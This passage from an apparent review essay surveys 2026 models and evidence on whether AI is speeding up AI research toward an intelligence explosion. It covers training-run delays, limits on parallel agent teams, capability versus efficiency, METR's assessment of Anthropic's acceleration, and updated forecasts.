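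The calculation by Chan and colleagues runs into the same problem before it reaches infinity. After about eight months, their software doubles in quality in less time than a three-month training run takes. After 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start, and quality doubles every two weeks. That pace is possible only if much of the improvement needs no new training run, or if training becomes much shorter.

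Given Ord's result, growth still speeds up if the return to research is above 1, until the rounds stop shrinking or the return falls. The process could also be fast or dangerous without a singularity. Ord notes that a constant tenfold speed-up would pack a decade of progress into each year.

The result also makes an explosion harder to recognise from data. If monthly growth rose from 10% to 20% to 30% and continued in that pattern, capability would stay finite at every date, although the data might look like the approach to a singularity. Some measures can also become infinite without a dramatic change in capability. If an AI never failed at the kinds of software task that METR uses, its time horizon would be infinite, but it might still be poor at other work.

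### Training runs and how to avoid them

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) had already estimated how much training time would slow the acceleration of AI progress. Its central estimate, before accounting for training time, was that software quality has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Companies also have to use one doubling of efficiency to halve the length of training runs. This raises the total to about six doublings, so acceleration takes only about 20% longer.

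This assumes that training runs have been getting shorter for some time. If full automation comes suddenly, the first automated researchers may start with a run of 100 days. Forethought simulated this case with software that initially doubles in quality every two to six weeks, and calculated how long it takes to become infinitely good:

| Doublings of software that double the pace | No training time | First run of 30 days | First run of 100 days |
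|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 2 | 3 months | – | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

The figures used by Chan and colleagues imply about 2.6 doublings, which falls between the second and third rows. Training time therefore makes an explosion within a few months unlikely, but does not prevent one within a year or two.

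The simulated delays could be too short. The model lets companies train the same AI continuously with half their computation, which is easier than starting from scratch. It also lets training speed up without limit, although some steps in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. Forethought accepts that the delay could be much longer if companies can't finish a run sooner by spreading it over more chips.

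The delays could also be too long, because many improvements don't need another long training run. Companies can give an existing model better tools and prompts, make it cheaper to run by storing its numbers less precisely, or train it further on particular skills. Chan and colleagues mention repeatedly improving the same model as a way around such runs, but say nobody knows how far this can go. Ord's doubt about scaffolds applies here too, since these improvements may run out until a better model arrives.

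### How many researchers can work at once

Unlike a second copy of a factory, a second copy of the same discovery adds almost nothing to output. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that only a limited number of researchers can usefully work at the same time.

The usual models allow for some duplicated effort. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, for example, the return to research is lower if researchers working in parallel get in one another's way. But these models set no limit on how much adding researchers can speed up research. With Chan and colleagues' average figures, doubling the number of researchers makes research 2.6 times as fast, whether there are a thousand of them or a billion. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers with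 today's tools could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

Trammell calls the means of dividing up, coordinating and recombining work "parallelization technology". Research then depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the technology that lets them work at once. There are three cases:

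- **The technology improves at least as fast as the number of AI researchers grows.** The earlier models are right.
- **It improves more slowly, but fast enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.** Growth still explodes, but later.
- **It improves only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth.** Automation may make progress faster, but progress does not keep accelerating.

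The table shows these cases using the figures from Chan and colleagues, in which each doubling of software quality doubles the number of AI researchers. The table assumes that the ceiling limits research from the start.

| Rise in the ceiling with each doubling of software quality | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 24% shorter | 17 months |
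| 80% | 12% shorter | 35 months |
| 65% | the same | never |
| 41% | 24% longer | never, because progress slows down |

A return to research above 1 is therefore no longer enough for an explosion on a fixed stock of chips, though a return below 1 still rules one out. The argument does not rule out an industrial explosion, because a second robot factory is as useful as the first.

Trammell gives two reasons for the ceiling. Some steps in an experiment have to happen in order, so more chips allow more experiments to run at once but don't make any of them finish sooner. A million researchers also need a million different useful things to do and a way to learn from one another's results.

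AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. A company can copy them with everything they know, and they can share code and experiment records without years of education. Trammell accepts that this could greatly raise the ceiling, but only once, and the number of AI researchers would then keep growing towards it.

A single jump in the ceiling might be enough, however. If the ceiling rose a thousandfold and stayed there, the number of AI researchers could double ten times before reaching it. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, ten doublings take about 18 months, and progress is by then more than ten times as fast. The ceiling might therefore matter only after most of an intelligence explosion had happened.

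Copies of one model also tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Today's AI researchers think much more alike than people do, though companies could eventually train AIs whose thinking varies more than people's.

### Tests with teams of agents

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. The fixed period matters because a project also slows down as it uses up the easy ideas, separately from any slowdown caused by agents duplicating work. Researchers could then repeat the test with better coordination tools to see how much they raise the ceiling.

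Nobody has done exactly this, but *Agensh* (2026) reports a related experiment in which teams of agents had six hours to reproduce pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. One agent's version passed 34% of the tests, while 128 agents reached 51% and 1,024 agents reached 55%. Eight agents took 90 minutes to pass 30% of the tests and 128 agents took 30 minutes, so 16 times as many agents worked about three times as fast. Rebuilding an existing program is probably easier to divide up than research, because the agents know from the start what each part should do.

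The result closest to Trammell's proposal is less encouraging. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) compared four agents working in parallel with a single agent. The four did better on three of four tasks, by 21% on one, but no better on the fourth, nanochat-autoresearch, where agents try to improve a small language model. Four agents are too few to locate a ceiling on the gains from parallel work, but the result suggests that it could be low for some AI research.

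Much larger teams have solved very hard problems. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), about 10,000 agents working at once produced OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. But OpenAI did not try a single agent for comparison, and human researchers moved agents between problems and passed on insights. *Avalon-M1* also cites tests of Claude Opus 5.5 in teams of one to a hundred agents, in which scores rose with team size, but by less and less.

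Diminishing returns also appear in *AIRA_2* (2026), which fits a formula to how different numbers of agents perform over time. The fit is weak evidence for a ceiling because the formula assumes both diminishing returns and a maximum score of 100.

Better organisation helps. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents with specialised roles that shared their experience wrote code for graphics chips that ran with 2–28% less delay than code from agents exploring independently. In *ResearchGym* (2026), however, an agent that could launch several experiments at once did worse than one that ran them in sequence, because it spent its time fixing coordination failures. Ways of dividing up work can improve, but none of these experiments measured whether they improve as fast as the number of agents grows.

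### Better judgement instead of more workers

A researcher who chooses better experiments needs fewer of them, including fewer that must run in sequence. Better judgement could therefore speed up research even if extra workers no longer helped. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this judgement on eight AI research problems. The AI or human under test could only propose experiments and interpret the results, while a separate AI wrote the code and ran one experiment at a time on a single chip, for up to 40 hours of computation.

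The best human attempts needed 2.3 times as much computation (range 1.15 to 4.37) as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same results. The leading models' advantage in computation has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of their final results is not improving any faster than before, and still doubles only about every 14.6 months.

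Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress. This raised the estimated chance that better research judgement alone could cause a singularity from 51% to 88%. The calculation assumes that the recent trend continues and that short experiments on one chip represent research at leading companies. Even if both assumptions are true, better judgement reduces the number of training runs but doesn't shorten any single run.

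### Smarter AI and cheaper AI

Ord observes that many models of an intelligence explosion really describe an explosion of labour, because their software improvements mostly let the same chips run more AI researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that in such models enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

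Tadepalli separates two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work each chip delivers on those tasks. If people still do the remaining tasks, and tasks are complements, total research can never exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where L is the amount of human research labour, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Smarter AI raises this ceiling. Cheaper AI adds researchers, much as population growth does in Jones's model, and brings research closer to the ceiling.

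The table shows research output as a multiple of what the human staff could do alone, for a σ of 0.5. AI labour is also measured in multiples of the human staff.

| Tasks AI can do | AI labour of 10 | AI labour of 100 | AI labour of 1,000 | Unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 90% | 11 | 55 | 93 | 100 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 926 | 10,000 |

If AI can do only half of the tasks, increasing AI labour a hundredfold, from 10 to 1,000, raises research output by just 10%. If AI labour stays at 10, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% adds nothing, because the same chips have to cover more tasks. Acceleration can sustain itself only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough, and extra progress in one cannot make up for too little in the other.

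Each condition requires a return above 1. For efficiency, this is the familiar return to research. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff at leading companies about 2.4-fold. As continuous rates these are 0.92 and 0.86, and their ratio gives a return of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to software. On METR's tasks, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work it could not do before. With a σ of 0.61, the return is about 3.5. This estimate is less secure than it looks because it assumes that a task's difficulty for AI depends only on how long the task takes a person. Choosing a research direction might take an expert an hour and still be harder for AI than a week of programming.

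Tadepalli then varied all the inputs at random within plausible ranges:

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both improve fast enough | 49% |
| Only efficiency is too slow | 37% |
| Only capability is too slow | 7% |
| Both are too slow | 7% |

The 49% depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so it is not a forecast. The finding that efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle is more robust, because efficiency had the lower of the two returns in 80% of the simulations.

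Tadepalli's model changes the earlier treatment of software quality as a single number, in which doubling the number of AI researchers is equivalent to doubling their capability. In the new model, growth can explode even though people always do some of the research, as long as their share shrinks fast enough. This agrees with Davidson and colleagues, but changes Aghion and colleagues' conclusion that growth cannot explode through research if some complementary tasks always need people. The model keeps the threshold of 1 and doesn't change the finding from the software debate that the return to research may be close to it.

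The model leaves out several things that could change the answer. It does not include compute for experiments, so it cannot show whether a shortage of chips for them would stop the loop. It includes AI with better research judgement than any person only as a gain in efficiency, and it does not cover full automation.

The efficiency estimate is also uncertain. Tadepalli's sources range from gains of about 9% a year, for improvements that help equally at any scale, to 3.2-fold a year, for the falling cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance. Using only the lowest figure would give a return of 0.1, and only the highest, 1.4. Knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

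## 2026: measurements of AI speeding up AI research

Most inputs to these models have been guesses, because AI companies rarely publish data on their own research. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed some figures, and in November METR reported on eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed

In June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argued in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that AI was already speeding up the company's work but could not yet develop its own successor without people. According to Fortune (2026), they reported that Claude accounted for 80% of new code and that each engineer shipped about eight times as much code as before 2025.

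The 80% figure measures who writes the code, not how much faster research goes. If engineers used to spend a fifth of their time writing code, and Claude did all of it instantly, they would get only 25% more done.

The eightfold increase in code is harder to interpret. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if a line of code is still worth as much as before 2025, every standard economic model implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree. Suppose a researcher used to spend half the time on code and half on other work, and research needs both in fixed proportions. Even if coding took no time, the researcher could do only twice as much other work and would need only twice as much code. So if engineers write eight times as much code, either other work limits them less than in this example, or coding used to take much more than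 half their time, or the extra code is worth less. A reader of Kwa's post favoured the last explanation, reporting that easier coding made it possible to test more product ideas but that good ones turned up about as often as before.

Anthropic also tested research judgement using real sessions in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing. According to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*, Anthropic gave the AI each session up to just before the researcher took a wrong turn. Claude Mythos Preview then chose a better next step 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5, an earlier Claude model.

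The test covers only moments when Anthropic's researchers were about to go wrong, so a score of 64% does not mean that Claude has better judgement than they do. The judge was another Claude model, according to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Maker's Code*, and may have given higher scores to suggestions like its own. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence than the 64% score alone, since both models faced the same selection of hard moments.

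In another test, Claude tries to speed up the code that trains a small model. Opus 4 made it 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. In this test, Claude has one number to improve and can measure the result immediately, which is rarely true of research.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding AI for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share cannot exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, but it could have risen from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%. Either way, OpenAI decided that AI coders were worth chips that could have run experiments. But the figure does not measure how much the research produced.

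### How much one index point has to add

Cunningham and colleagues used such figures for their estimate that one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index adds about 9% to research effort, when a self-sustaining acceleration needs 15%. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

They take the return to research to be 1. The last number is 6.5. It comes from comparing models' training compute with their scores on the index, where ten times the compute goes with about 15 more points. They assume that better algorithms raise the score as much as the compute they save. The condition is then

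1 × x × 6.5 > 1, or x > 0.154

A 15% increase in research effort makes algorithms about 15% better, which adds one more point, so each point is enough to produce the next.

For the actual gain, they note that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive. A factor of 4 spread over 16 points is

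4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9% per point. At that rate, each point leads to only 0.56 of another, and the gains die out unless chips and staff keep growing.

The result depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. In the next table, research effort triples every year and only the growth in algorithmic efficiency varies.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
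|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

All four rates come from published estimates. At Ho's estimate of tenfold a year, a gain of 9% per point is enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

The fourfold productivity gain is even less certain. Staff reported it for Mythos Preview, while the 16 points describe Opus 4.8. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a literal fourfold gain would mean that AI helped Anthropic as much as having employees who did four hours of work in every hour, including their meetings and thinking. The essay calls this very unlikely. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) gave the company's staff survey little weight because of its small sample,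 coarse questions and framing, and because people are poor at judging their own speed-up.

Controlled trials have become harder to run. METR had compared how long developers took with and without AI, but by February 2026 many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without it. METR (2026) concluded that their absence probably made AI look less useful than it was. Some developers also ran several agents at once, so nobody could tell how long any one task took.

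Even an accurate survey would measure only the productivity of people, who are one of several inputs to research. If labour has a weight of one-third and experiments have the other two-thirds, a fourfold gain in labour productivity with no change in experiments raises research effort by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain had come over the last eight points, the gain per point would be above the threshold.

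They also describe a way to estimate the gain without surveys. Older studies imply that one index point has about the same effect as running 15–30% more AI researchers. If companies spend their research budgets efficiently, 1% more AI labour raises research output by 1% times AI labour's share of the budget. For one point to add 15% to research output, AI labour would need to make up between half and all of research spending. At a tenth of spending, a point would add 1.5–3%. No company publishes this share, which is why the starting point of OpenAI's hundredfold increase matters.

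Whitfill and Cunningham, writing for METR, describe the calibration as very loose and a first draft. They do not find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI could become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. The feedback loop requires only narrow capabilities.

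Let n be the combined strength of the feedback on algorithmic progress, both directly from existing algorithms and through narrow capabilities. Algorithms improve at a rising rate if n is above 1. Broad capabilities do so only if

n + s > 1

where s measures how the benefit of better algorithms for broad capabilities changes as algorithms improve. If each further 1% improvement in algorithms reduces that benefit by 0.5%, s is −0.5. With n at 1.2, algorithms would accelerate, but the total for broad capabilities would be 0.7, so their growth would slow down. This could happen if broad skills depended on data that better algorithms could not replace.

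Narrow progress would probably extend beyond AI research to other work that computers can check, such as mathematics and software. An AI trying only to raise benchmark scores might also discover a way to learn from very few examples, which would help with almost everything.

### Naam and Lambert on why the loop may stay weak

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, but uses Cunningham and colleagues' model to estimate that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. This gap is much wider than the one between 15% and 9%, but the corrections above are enough to produce it. With a labour weight of one-third, a fourfold productivity gain leaves the loop about five times too weak, and a twofold gain leaves it about ten times too weak.

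Naam adds that each further step takes exponentially more resources and that companies may need better AI just to keep up the old pace. He finds no sign of a runaway acceleration, but says that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so. Noah Smith, the economics writer who published Naam's essay, was agnostic. Smith doubted that the question mattered much in practice, because the AI of 2040 would "look godlike" even without a runaway acceleration.

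Drawing on experience of training models, Nathan Lambert argues in an essay for Interconnects that AI agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's error on a test set, but that a lower error does not guarantee a model people find more useful. Lambert writes that over 90% of the difficulty in the last stages of training lies in gaining the final 1–3% of performance without damaging other abilities. AutoML, a field that aimed to automate the design of AI models, raised similar hopes during Lambert's doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, but it never changed the job of designing them.

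Lambert also expects people to run out of useful work for agents. One researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, and some can manage 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 tasks a day. The general rule is Amdahl's law, from computer engineering. If 90% of a project can be split among agents and 10% has to be done step by step, four agents make it about 3 times as fast, 40 make it 8 times as fast, and no number can make it more than 10 times as fast.

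Finally, people decide who gets the chips. The improvements agents made at the time used less than a million dollars of computation a day, and Lambert doubts that any company would let AI run unsupervised experiments with billions of dollars' worth.

The first of these objections fits the distinction between narrow and broad capabilities, and it can't be resolved with tests that measure a single number. The second resembles Trammell's argument about parallel work, which tests with teams of agents have not yet settled. One reader of the essay replied that AI can generate nearly unlimited mathematical training data, and that this would offset the growing complexity.

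Lambert expected 2026 to "feel like a huge step" but did not expect a take-off to start. That view is consistent with a single jump to a faster pace, but not with a pace that keeps rising.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied whether Anthropic's progress had sped up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models.

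In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026), METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence for this is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Estimate | Speed of progress, compared with before |
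|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate both its later progress and its speedup. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

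Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that data from released models alone could still fit a single jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged trend. That explanation no longer works when unreleased internal models are included.

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, but considers this very uncertain. It thinks other factors influenced the start of the speed-up in late 2025. Without people, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Lorica reports that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

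Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, both of which are needed to model self-improvement. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers with full access might still have disagreed.

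Bot Mutiny reports other weaknesses in the process. Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computation between safety and capabilities. One METR researcher had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions.

Benchmarks may also exaggerate the speed-up. Anthropic's models now solve most of the problems in many tests, which makes further gains harder to measure. Associated Press reporters Chan and Huamani (2026) explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the acceleration may be limited to tasks that a computer can grade. METR measured mostly what Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities.

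### More chips or better research?

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. Anthropic's computing capacity has grown very quickly, but training compute grew in the earlier period too, so it could explain the acceleration only if it had begun to grow faster.

That finding concerns the chips that train models. Extra chips for experiments, or for running more copies of Claude as researchers, could still have helped speed up research. In that case AI would be doing more of the research, but the speed-up would also depend on new chips, so it would be weak evidence of what AI could achieve with a fixed number of chips.

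New ideas may also explain faster progress. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated, apparently because companies had introduced reasoning models. People can speed up progress this way without AI doing more of the research. METR (2026) had warned in July that estimating AI's share of progress requires separate estimates for human research and training compute. Capability trends also lag behind research, because a discovery raises scores only once a model uses it.

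A doubling of speed does not show that acceleration has become self-sustaining. If each index point leads to a fraction L of another, and chips and staff keep growing at their old rates, progress eventually becomes

1 / (1 − L)

times as fast as without the loop. A doubling corresponds to an L of 0.5, half the strength needed for the acceleration to continue by itself. Cunningham and colleagues' 9% gives an L of 0.56 and progress about 2.3 times as fast, so their calibration and METR's estimate agree surprisingly well. Naam's estimate implies an L of 0.1 to 0.2, which would make progress at most 25% faster. Unless other causes explain most of METR's result, the loop is stronger than Naam thinks.

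The formula gives the loop's final speed, which takes time to reach. If the loop became strong only recently, its true strength could be well above 0.5.

### How much faster researchers must be working

If AI has doubled the speed of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's figure:

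1. Progress comes from better software and more training compute. If each used to contribute half, and compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve 3 times as fast to double the total. If software used to contribute two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Since AI may not explain the whole speed-up, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
2. Software research needs labour and experiments. If both matter equally and the supply of experiments has not sped up, labour has to rise by the square of the gain in software, or 4 to 9 times.
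3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's guess for today is about 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times with the company's internal models. This seems to support the estimate, but the self-reports are no more reliable than the earlier fourfold figure. The second step also assumes that labour can replace experiments fairly easily, which the 2025 debate did not settle. If it cannot, even a hundredfold gain in labour might not double the speed of progress, and METR's result would need another explanation.

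If productivity did rise from 4 to 12 times its original level, that would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, unless the models gained more than about seven index points over the same period. The calculation again treats people as the only input to research.

### Anthropic's own threshold

According to Cotra's summary, Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is reached only if Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI doing the research, not from faster growth in chips or other inputs.

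In August Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that a private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, though Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

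Anthropic first wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, then stated in an amended filing on 10 November that it had done so. It based this statement on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Under the policy, an expected doubling counts as much as an observed one, so the statement does not confirm that AI has already doubled the speed of Anthropic's research.

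### Effects on companies and national output

Outside the AI industry, the measured effects are still small. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives by Ivan Yotzov and co-authors, in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, which implies that they expected to need about 0.6% less labour. The expected productivity gain, under half a percentage point a year, is closer to Acemoglu's forecast than to any model of explosive growth.

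Growth in national output and productivity was also still ordinary in the Stanford lab's indicators for July 2026. These statistics miss some of AI's benefit, because people value chatbots at much more than they pay for them. They also lag too far behind to show any effect of the models that Anthropic and OpenAI were using internally in the autumn.

AI companies' own revenue is growing much faster. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a yearly rate of 8-fold in early 2026. The total's growth can accelerate even if no individual company's does. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose.

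This revenue can pay for more chips long before AI visibly affects national output. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the economic feedback loop can run through a single company in this way. So far, though, AI companies have relied more on investors than on customers to finance their research.

### Forecasts of acceleration

Forecasters did not expect this much acceleration so soon. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and forecasters with outstanding records gave 8%. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. People inside the companies were more confident. In May, Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a chance of over 60% that an AI would fully train its own successor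 by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

METR's assessment changed some forecasts within days. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take 80% of a doubling to mean that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). Three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of this by November at less than 4%. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means AI good enough that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all office work before 2028.

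They used several methods to estimate when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Running the AI Futures Model and keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

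The dates are close together, but the methods share much of their evidence, since all of them rely largely on data from Anthropic. The last method also keeps only a small, unusual minority of runs from a model that had just made a badly wrong prediction. Lifland and colleagues tried to find out why but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the runs to match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the predicted date moved later.

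The forecasts also depend on the choice of METR estimate. The same calculation gives a speed-up from AI of 1.7 with the figure of 2 for Anthropic, but 1.3 with the figure of 1.4 for all developers. The lower result is within the range Greenblatt had expected for the year.
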